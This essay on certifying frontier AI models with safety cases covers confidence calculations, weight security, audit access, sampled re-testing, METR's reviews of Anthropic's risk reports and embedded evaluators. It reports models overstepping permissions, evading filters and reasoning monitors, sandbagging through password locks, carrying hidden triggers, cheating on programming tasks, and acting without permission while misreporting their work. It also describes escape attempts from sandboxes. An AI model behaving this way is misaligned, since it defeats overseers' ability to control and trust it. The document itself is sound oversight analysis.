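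Releasing a model gradually can help with separate failures, since the developer will notice if the model oversteps more often or the filter starts to miss more. But Clymer and colleagues warn that failures with a common cause can occur without such signs. Several months without an incident would therefore be weaker evidence against these failures than against separate ones.

### How doubt adds up

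Even if the developer measures the barrier properly, it can't be certain of any step. Suppose the certifier puts these levels of confidence on the four claims that the case depends on:

| Claim | Basis | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model attempts to overstep in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks | Measured | 95% | 5% |
| The filter fails in at most 1 in 100 attempts | Measured | 95% | 5% |
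| The test tasks and provoked attempts resemble real ones | Assumed | 90% | 10% |
| The model has no way round the filter | Assumed | 90% | 10% |

The argument needs all four claims to be true. In the worst case, no two claims are false together, so the chance that at least one is false is 5 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 30%, and the certifier can rely on only 70% confidence in the whole argument. If the claims are independent, confidence is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 73%. If all the doubts arise in the same circumstances, confidence could be as high as 90%, but the developer would have to show that they do.

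To guarantee 95% confidence in the whole, with doubt spread equally across the claims, the developer would have to reduce the doubt about each one to 1.25%. This is fairly easy for the measured claims. S1 would need about 4,380 tasks without a failure, compared with 3,000 at 95% confidence, and the filter would need about 440 clean trials. However, running more tests of the same kind wouldn't make the assumptions more certain. A developer in this position should spend its next month comparing the test tasks with customers' work and looking for ways to get around the filter.

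This calculation treats two different things as the same. The 95% from a test means that a non-compliant model would pass at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a model that passed has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on what share of submitted models comply. Suppose compliant models pass 97% of the time and non-compliant ones 5%. If half of all submitted models comply, about 95% of those that pass will be compliant. If only one in ten complies, the share falls to about 68%. The 90% for an assumption is different again, because it is somebody's judgement.

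Safety researchers have long criticised such calculations. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Supporters had mostly shown that each method gave a sensible answer in one example, and had rarely tested it by experiment or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway found cases where the methods gave implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

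The S2 example shows one way this can happen. If the developer forgot to state the assumption that the model cannot get around the filter, the argument would be worse, but its guaranteed figure would rise from 70% to 80% because the sum would include one fewer doubt.

In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues reached a similar view after applying an established assurance method to an argument that an AI model couldn't help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument. A certifier could use the figures to find the weakest claim and ask for better evidence, but it would be unwise to make 70%, or any other total, the pass mark.

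### The security argument

The case for S2 assumes that the model runs behind the filter, but a thief who copied the weights could run it without one. The developer could then claim at best the S1 figure of 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the limit in S2, and only if the thief used the model as customers do. If the thief instead trained the model to attack other people's systems, neither figure would apply. Clymer and colleagues therefore make secure weights a precondition for control and trustworthiness arguments. An inability argument could still hold after a theft, but only if the thief couldn't train the missing ability into the model.

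A short security argument for the S2 case might cover four things:

| What the developer protects | From whom | Evidence | What a breach does to the safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Criminal groups, insiders, states | Attempted thefts by hired testers; a record of everyone able to copy the file; limits on how much data can leave | The model can run without its barrier |
| The filter and the operator's list | Intruders, careless staff, the model itself | Attempts to change the settings from every account the model can reach | The filter's measured failure rate no longer applies |
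| Training data and code | Insiders, and outsiders who plant material online | Filtering of the data; a second person's approval of each change | A hidden trigger could make the model overstep although it passed S1 |
| The test tasks | Outsiders, and staff who train the model | Access records; a search for the tasks in the training data | The model may have practised on the test |

The developer also has to state how strong an attacker it expects to stop. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each should probably withstand: amateurs at level 1, professionals looking for easy targets at level 2, criminal groups and insiders at level 3, routine operations by the most capable states at level 4, and those states' top-priority operations at level 5. The outside attacker in the European Code closely matches RAND's description of the level 3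 attacker.

A certifier that accepts level 3 also accepts that a determined state could probably steal the model. That may be reasonable if the model adds little to what the state can already do, but the safety case has to include that reason. If the certifier treated "nobody steals the weights" as a fifth claim and gave it 90% confidence, the guaranteed figure for S2 would fall from 70% to 60%.

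A failure rate is also less useful for security than for ordinary mistakes. A filter that fails at random one time in 100 stops most mistakes by a model that isn't trying to get past it, but an attacker who finds the weak point can use it every time. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically kept safety and security cases apart, despite some efforts to combine them, and object to AI researchers mixing the two without explanation. For a frontier model, the developer probably has to write the two cases separately but mark every place where one relies on the other.

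The safety and security arguments can become circular. The safety argument might assume that the network around the model is secure, while the security argument assumes that the model won't attack that network. A model that breaks out would make both assumptions false at once. The developer can avoid this circularity by treating the model as one of the attackers in its security tests.

OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from inside its research systems, escape their security boundaries, or contact agents from which the company has isolated them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If the models find no weakness, that is strong evidence of security only if they searched thoroughly. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October after tightening its controls, and three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group,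 announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, as Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

### OpenAI's public arguments

*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also describes how OpenAI decides whether a model may move from research to internal use and then to customers. OpenAI doesn't call this process a safety case, though it says it has introduced safety cases as a process. If the process described is read as an argument, its main claim is that the combined protections at each stage are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The strategy is to use several layers of protection, including sandboxing, monitoring, alignment and controls on the wider system, so that if one fails, others can limit the damage. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training,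 when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system controls once the model has wider access.

This argument has the same form and the same weak point as the one for S2. OpenAI's monitors work better when a model writes down its intentions in its reasoning. If a model had learned to leave plans to cheat out of its reasoning, it might get past the monitor and also look well aligned in tests, so two layers would fail for the same reason. OpenAI recognises part of the problem, since it measures how easily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour during training and before deployment. A certifier would also need to know how often the remaining layers stop a model that has got past its monitor.

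The certifier has much the same difficulty with the word "sufficient" as with "acceptable" in the European Code. For S2, a reader could check whether the evidence supports the figure of 1 in 100,000, but OpenAI's staff decide what is sufficient at each stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review their conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

OpenAI has nevertheless held back a model over a problem very close to the scope condition. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission and used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was worse than its predecessor in these respects and less honest with users about what it had done. The decision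 suggests that OpenAI takes the condition seriously, but other developers can't tell from it how much overstepping would have been acceptable.

At about the same time, OpenAI began to apply safety cases to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

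OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover training but not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. Developers would avoid rewarding models for exploiting faults in their tasks, and penalise attempts to hack the test environment. They would track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds for blocking a run. They would keep records that nobody can alter, and use live monitoring that can pause a run before it does harm. Several senior managers would review the safety argument, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the argument in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to find its faults early.

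These are mostly good practices, and many would produce evidence for a case like the one for S2, but a list of practices isn't yet an argument. Tamper-proof records help investigators after an incident, for example, but the developer still has to explain how those records make an escape less likely. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that adopting all the guidelines would be a big improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worried about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted developers to treat an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up, much as the plan for S1 counts blocked attempts.

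### Evidence from before the tests

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that most work on AI safety cases starts too late. Engineers in other hazardous industries begin the case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They record the hazards they found, the design changes they made in response, and the risk that remained. AI researchers often take a finished model instead and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an aircraft, which is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, and whose record of not crashing in tests is only part of the evidence.

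They count Clymer and colleagues' framework among the examples because it focuses on the decision to deploy. Their more basic objection is that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their record in other industries, but that record is no reason to trust a safety case that leaves out the methods those industries use.

The incidents of 2026 support part of this criticism. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any decision to deploy. The AI Security Institute wrote in October that risks were emerging earlier, during development. A case that begins when the developer asks to release a model would not cover these earlier risks.

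But evidence from development is weaker for a model than for an aircraft, because nobody can calculate how a change in training data will affect how often the model oversteps. So a developer that followed every good practice would still have to run the S1 test.

A model's history is more useful for the assumptions that tests can't settle. Records showing that training penalised the model for getting round obstacles would give some reason to expect its behaviour in the test to carry over to other tasks. Records of the data used to train the model and its AI monitor would help a certifier judge whether the two are likely to make the same mistakes. If a developer waits until after training to collect this evidence, the records may not exist.

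Feakins and colleagues also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal to turn safety cases into hard standards where possible. They think fixed rules defeat the purpose of a method meant to adapt to each system. One example from Clymer and colleagues is a rule that a developer must secure a model's weights once the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. The rule rests on the argument that a model is probably safe if it can't do this, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors it well.

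Certification can accommodate both views. The certifier needs S2 to stay fixed during an application, so that the developer knows what it must show. The developer can still change how it shows this, for example by adding a second barrier after finding a way around the first. The certifier should also record the argument behind each fixed number, so that it can tell when the number needs to change.

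## Checking the data and the argument

For S2, the certifier now has records of 6,300 tasks and about 300 filter trials, along with a four-step argument. (The figures for S1 and S2 are still invented.) Before deciding, the certifier has to confirm that the developer tested the model it plans to deploy, inspect the records, repeat some of the experiments, run its own tests, and look for faults in the argument.

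A certifier that could only send the model prompts and read its answers would do most of this badly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this level of access black-box access. White-box access also lets the certifier inspect the model's weights and internal calculations and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the leading commercial models had relied mainly on black-box access.

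Casper and colleagues give several reasons why testing a model's outputs is not enough. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare trigger. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. And a black-box tester can't examine the parts of the system separately. This last limit would prevent a proper check of the S2 argument, which multiplies the model's rate of attempts by the filter's rate of failure. If no connection gets out, a black-box tester can't tell whether the model never tried or the filter stopped it.

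Testers with white-box access can use the model's internal calculations to find which changes to a prompt make it more likely to misbehave, and can use software to search for the worst prompt. They can also train the model further, which thorough elicitation requires.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box access. It treats such access as the necessary minimum, because outputs are concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice and the method works on any model. This is correct for S1, which limits what the model does. Nobody can yet work out a failure rate from the weights, so the certifier needs ordinary runs as well as the deeper access.

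Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access would make their models easier to steal. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run whatever processes they like on a model without being able to copy its weights. A certifier should prefer this arrangement too, since an agency that kept copies of every developer's best model would be an obvious target for spies.

| Step | Access the certifier needs | What it could miss with outputs alone |
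|---|---|---|
| Confirm the model's identity | The weights file and the machines that serve customers | A switch to a slightly different model |
| Inspect the records | Logs, code, training data and staff | Tests that the developer ran but didn't report |
| Repeat experiments | The same model, tools, settings and safeguards, with their logs | Attempts that a safeguard blocked |
| Run private tests | The ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
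| Attack the argument | All of the above, plus internal reviews and incident reports | Contrary evidence that the developer left out |

### Confirming that it is the same model

The certifier can identify a model by its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the string. The certifier records the hash when testing begins and compares it with the hash of the file on the machines that serve customers. It must also do this for the safeguards and the developer's standing instructions to the model, because changing either could alter the failure rate even if the weights stayed the same.

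A dishonest developer could show inspectors one model and serve customers another. *Certified Safe* calls this model substitution and counts it among the hardest problems in enforcing certification. One possible remedy is hardware that helps verify which model a developer trained. Another is an identifier for each model, like those the FDA requires on medical devices, though it is unclear how well they would work against a developer determined to cheat.

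The certifier could also pose as an ordinary customer and compare the answers it gets with those of the certified model. But a model's answers vary between runs, so the certifier could miss a subtle change.

Even a matching hash doesn't prove that the tests measured the model's real abilities. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model until someone enters a password. If a developer submitted one, the hash would match but the capability tests would understate its abilities, much as Volkswagen's laboratory tests understated its cars' emissions. To detect this, the certifier would have to train the model further or examine how the developer trained it.

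### Inspecting the records

A good first check is to compare the number of tasks reported with the number run. Suppose the developer reports 6,300 tasks for S1, but its computing logs show 12,600 tasks of the same kind in March. The extra tasks may have an innocent explanation, such as a rehearsal to check the software. Or the developer may have failed the test, run a retest that the plan didn't allow, and reported only the second result.

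Reviewers next check the transcripts that the scoring software marked as clean. If they read 300 of them at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the software missed failures in fewer than 1% of tasks. But 1% of 6,300 tasks is 63, so the software could still have missed dozens of failures, and the pass mark allows only two. The reviewers would do better to read the transcripts in which the model met an obstacle, and to give the software other transcripts that contain known failures and see how many it catches.

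Logs can be false or incomplete, so the certifier also needs to talk to the people who ran the tests. Volkswagen gave regulators technical-sounding excuses for its emissions figures until August 2015, when an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told the regulators about the devices used to cheat emissions tests. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends protecting and perhaps rewarding whistleblowers. The SEC, the US securities regulator, awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021. Whistleblowers may also be the best defence against a developer that secretly lets its engineers use an uncertified copy of a model.

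### Repeating a sample of the experiments

Repeating every experiment would double the cost of testing, so *Certified Safe* suggests repeating a representative sample and not telling the developer which experiments are in it. Suppose there are 60 experiments, the developer has falsified three, and the certifier repeats 12 at random. It misses all three only if they are all among the 48 it doesn't repeat:

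48/60 × 47/59 × 46/58 = 0.505

The certifier therefore has about a 49% chance of repeating at least one falsified experiment. To raise this to 90%, it would have to repeat 32 experiments, more than half of the total.

| Falsified experiments out of 60 | Chance of hitting at least one with 12 repeats | Chance with 32 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 53% |
| 3 | 49% | 90% |
| 6 | 75% | 99% |

A 49% chance of getting caught may still deter a developer that needs the certifier's approval for every future model. But a single falsified result about the filter could get a dangerous model certified, and a sample of 12 would probably miss it. The certifier should therefore repeat the few experiments on which the argument depends, and pick the rest of its sample at random.

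These figures assume that repeating a falsified experiment always exposes the falsification. Suppose the model failed four of the 6,300 tasks for S1, which is also its average for a set that size, but the developer reported two. A fresh set of 6,300 tasks would produce two failures or fewer about 24% of the time, and the repeat would then not expose the false report. If all three falsified experiments had the same 24% chance of passing a repeat, the certifier's chance of exposing at least one with 12 repeats would fall from 49% to about 40%.

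Honestly reported results can also fail a repeat test by chance. If a model's true failure rate is two in 6,300 tasks, a repeat of the same size will produce three or more failures about a third of the time. One bad repeat is weak evidence of fraud, but it is a reason to read the transcripts and ask questions. The certifier should decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a discrepancy.

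A repeat also reproduces any fault in the developer's set-up. Scoring software that misses a kind of failure will miss it again, so the certifier should use its own software where it can. Some experiments, such as the eight-week laboratory trial with beginners, are too slow to repeat, so someone from the certifier should be present the first time.

### Running private tests

*Certified Safe* expects the regulator to build up a collection of tests that no developer has seen. These can be much smaller than the developer's tests if they target a likely weakness. For example, the model that breaks its permissions in 9% of tasks with an obstacle, and never otherwise, would have a 99% chance of failing at least once in 50 tasks with obstacles, but only about a 4% chance in 50 ordinary tasks, where obstacles are rare.

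Private tests also show whether good results carry over to new settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate when testers move from a single model to several agents working together, because many more things can affect the outcome. A certifier should therefore be cautious about a private test of cooperating agents, even one it designed itself.

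The private tests have to run where the developer can't record them, or they won't stay private.

### Attacking the argument

Accurate data can still support a bad argument. A reviewer can go through the argument step by step and ask how the claim could be false even if everything offered in support of it were true. Four questions find many of the faults, applied here to S2:

| Question | A fault the reviewer might find | What to ask for |
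|---|---|---|
| Is a threat missing? | The model leaves a script that runs after its final report, when the task has ended and nobody is counting | Tests that keep monitoring the operator's systems after each task |
| Does the evidence bear on the claim? | The S1 test stopped each task at 100 million tokens, but customers may let the model work for longer | Longer tests, or a limit on customers' tasks |
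| Which assumptions has nobody tested? | Operators list the right files, accounts and networks | Lists that early customers wrote, with a count of the mistakes |
| Did the developer leave out contrary evidence? | An internal team got past the filter in February, and the developer tested only its repair | Every result for the filter, and any objections from staff |

A single missing threat can defeat the argument. If the model left a script that reached a third party in 1 of every 50,000 tasks, it would break S2 at twice the permitted rate, even if every number in the developer's calculation was correct.

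The reviewer can find the first three kinds of fault by reading the argument carefully, but needs access to records or people to find the fourth. The developer also has the most reason not to help the reviewer find this fourth kind.

### Nimrod, and the case against safety cases

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. The Nimrod's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, was supposed to find dangers of this kind.

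Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had been a paper exercise. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly reading the reports. Asking which hazards were still open could have exposed the problem in an afternoon.

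Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that confirmation bias leads engineers who have to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to start by assuming the system is dangerous and look for ways it could cause harm. She also noted that most papers in favour of safety cases offered opinions, with little data on whether the method works.

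Defenders reply that confirmation bias affects every method. A developer that submits only test results can also choose the flattering ones, and critics can at least challenge a written argument. Some defenders have changed the method in response. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed eliminative argumentation, in which the author lists reasons to doubt each claim and gains confidence only by ruling them out.

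Another reply is to have someone argue against the developer's safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators review a "risk case" alongside it. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason to be careful with the name and format, but it is little reason not to pay someone to criticise the safety case.

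Feakins and colleagues blame "paper safety" on writing safety cases separately from the work of managing risk. They also report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases would harm developers' thinking, and that he would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence.

Leveson's criticism is persuasive when applied to the people who write these arguments. Certification can't avoid it by dropping the argument, because someone still has to infer from results on 6,300 tasks how the model will behave over a year of use. The certifier can assign the job of finding flaws in the argument to people whose careers won't suffer if they find them.

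### What METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's arguments

The best public evidence on how such reviews work for AI comes from METR, which has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk arguments. The first concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed, with reservations, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

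Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique and samples of test data. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that the model hadn't held back on tests during training. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone reading that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and revised its report after finding that the pressure might not have been negligible, which nobody could have discovered by prompting the model.

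METR could check less than it wanted to. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers but managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models. Still, the review improved the argument. An earlier draft listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones.

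For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about the tests of the model's intentions. METR thought the model could probably recognise the artificial scenarios, and Anthropic hadn't examined closely how this affected the results. METR also knew of misbehaviour the tests hadn't caught. On one set of long programming tasks, the model had cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR was unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model very probably couldn't hide bad goals from the tests.

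Anthropic's main evidence that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher was a survey of 16 employees. Five of them at first said that it could or probably would within three months. Anthropic contacted those five, and later reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The lowest estimate that anyone could choose was "<50% chance", which is much weaker than "very low". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer, but following up only the worrying answers is a good example of the bias that Leveson described.

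METR judged that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own evaluations and partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR's review of the sabotage argument also relied on the model's record since release, which covered only a few weeks.

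A certifier deciding before release would have no such record. On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low, so a certifier with only that evidence would have had to refuse the certificate or ask for more evidence. An argument good enough for a reviewer who can watch a released model may be too weak for a certificate, though this doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

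METR dropped some of its objections (two significant and six minor) after Anthropic revised the sabotage report for Opus 4.6. None of the three reviews listed an issue serious enough to make METR reject the main conclusion. However, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR disclosed this and wants to limit the company's control to redactions. Anthropic did not veto either review, but readers can't know whether it would have vetoed a much harsher one.

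### When the checkers work for the company

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Boeing employees did part of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The 2020 report on the aircraft by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and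 the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know this.

*Certified Safe* adds that Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the aircraft from one requirement of its certification basis. In 2021 the company agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. Boeing employees who also had a duty to the regulator had seen the contrary evidence. In a 2016 company survey, about four in ten employees in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

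A frontier AI certifier would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because it would need many skilled people. METR's three reviews took about ten, three and seven weeks, and each covered only one kind of risk. Checking a certification basis with dozens of conditions would require several review teams at once, and more if two developers applied in the same month.

Outside assessors are an alternative to employees, but the developer often chooses them and decides what they see, and sometimes pays them. An assessor may avoid a dispute with the developer because it could lose access to the next model, much as a private verifier may avoid disputes with the clients it depends on. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC for *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

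### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic and give them about the same access as employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a company can follow a model's training and question the people responsible, and so might find contrary evidence that the company would leave out of a finished report.

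Anthropic first named Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It is hard to see how Accenture meets these requirements.

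METR's arrangement is stronger. By 15 October, six of its employees had desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, has less access and needs approval to publish.

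In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the actual reason, evaluators who depend on staff to volunteer information will learn less if staff believe the dismissals were over communication with evaluators.

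OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, examining whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought their access fell short of what Altman had promised.

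Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they report to an agency that can act on what they find. METR's team can publish a warning but can't stop a release.

The team also has no routine access to the design of Anthropic's models, because its members may work with other companies. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that Opus 4 did no large amount of hidden computation between the words it wrote, since a model that did could reason where no monitor can read. The answer depends partly on the model's design. Anthropic decides when the stakes justify sharing such details, and says it will generally try to share them when they do.

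## Deciding, limiting the release and keeping the certificate valid

METR's staff inside Anthropic can publish what they find, but a certifier must also act on its findings. Suppose the certifier has finished checking the case for S2. The model overstepped in two of 6,300 tasks, and the filter stopped all 300 attempts to get past it. (The figures for S1 and S2 are still invented.) Nobody has confirmed that the test tasks resemble customers' work or that the model has no other way out. The certifier can approve the release as planned, approve it within limits, ask for more evidence, or refuse.

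*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that a regulator could require more tests, more safeguards or further training on different data if tests don't show that a model is acceptably safe. The amount of work these involve varies greatly. More tests leave the existing evidence intact, but further training produces a different model, so the developer has to repeat many of the old tests. For S2, the certifier should ask for a comparison between the test tasks and customers' work, because another 6,300 tasks of the same kind wouldn't resolve the doubt.

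A certifier can also use requests for evidence to refuse a model without giving reasons. To prevent this, the certifier should send its questions in one list, tie each to a step in the argument, and say what answer would be sufficient. An outright refusal makes sense when the model plainly fails a condition and no narrower release would avoid the problem.

### What a wrong decision costs

Let p be the chance that a model isn't ready, H the harm from approving an unready model, and B the benefit from approving a ready one. Approval does more good than harm on average if

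p × H < (1 − p) × B, which means p < B / (B + H).

The certifier can accept up to a 9% chance that the model isn't ready if H is ten times B, but only up to 1% if H is 100 times B. In the earlier example where half of all submitted models comply, about 5% of those that pass the S1 test don't meet its limit. The certifier could therefore approve such a model when H is ten times B but not when it is 100 times B.

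Limiting the release can change the decision. Suppose B is 1, H is 100 and p is 5%. Full release then has an expected value of 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, while refusal has a value of zero. If releasing to a few customers brings a tenth of the benefit and a hundredth of the harm, its expected value is 0.095 − 0.05 = 0.045, slightly better than refusal. The limited release also produces records of real work, which the calculation leaves out.

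Nobody can estimate H or B well for a frontier model. Limiting the number of users also doesn't reduce every harm in proportion, because one customer would be enough to start a pandemic. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing kinds of release than for deciding whether a particular model passes.

Wrong approvals are also easier to notice than wrong refusals. A dangerous approval leads to victims and hearings, while the people who would have benefited from a refused model rarely know it. Officials therefore have a personal reason to refuse too often. Publishing an estimate of the lost benefit with each refusal would help a little to counter this. However, a certifier can reverse a wrong refusal the next month, but it can't undo the harm from a wrong approval.

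### The burden of proof and the missed deadline

The developer should carry the burden of proof before release because it has the model, the records and the staff who trained it. If the certifier had to prove danger, a developer could improve its chances of certification by testing less. But no developer can prove that a model has no unknown dangers, so the certifier should have to prove any danger outside the listed conditions.

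American drug law shows the risk of treating a regulator's silence as approval. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA stopped it within 60 days. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, received an application for thalidomide. She repeatedly found it incomplete, and each request for more data restarted the 60 days, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days and barred companies from selling a new drug until the agency approved it.

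Kelsey protected the public by making the deadline almost meaningless. A less stubborn official might not have done so. Even so, several of the 2026 proposals would let a developer release its model if the government missed a deadline.

Under a better rule, a missed deadline would never authorise a release, but a named senior official would have to decide within a week and give written reasons. If that official also failed to act, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, though not an approval. Any limited release that the certifier had already allowed would continue in the meantime. The deadline would be extended by any time the certifier spent waiting for data from the developer, so the developer couldn't gain by answering slowly.

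### The deployment card

In Salvador's *Certified Safe*, the deployment card turns a decision into rules inspectors can enforce. It would list the permitted uses and could also include emergency shutdown procedures, outside monitoring, oversight by people or other AI models, and security requirements for the sites that run the model. The requirements would depend on the kind of deployment, much as the FAA has separate standards for airliners and helicopters. For instance, a model for trusted staff might face fewer requirements on bias than one for the public.

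A card for the model in the S2 example might look like this (all invented):

| Entry | What the card allows or requires |
|---|---|
| Version | The weights, safeguards and standing instructions whose hashes the certifier recorded |
| Users | The developer's staff and up to 20 businesses that have someone responsible for the list of permitted systems |
| Volume | At most 50,000 tasks a month |
| Tools | Work on the operator's own network; no access to code-sharing websites |
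| Safeguards | The filter and a monitor must both be running, and a task stops if either fails |
| Shutdown | The developer can stop every task within an hour |
| Reports | Any action that reaches a third party, within a day; a count of all unauthorised actions, monthly |
| Wider release | The developer may apply after 300,000 tasks without a breach of S2 |

The volume limit is about 0.6% of the 100 million tasks a year assumed when the certifier set S2. If the developer doesn't want to wait six months for a wider release, it could provide better evidence on the two untested assumptions.

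The card describes the kind of customer instead of naming each one. Approving customers one by one, as the government did with GPT-5.6, gives officials close control when there are 20 customers but would be unworkable with 20,000. Published criteria also make favouritism easier to spot.

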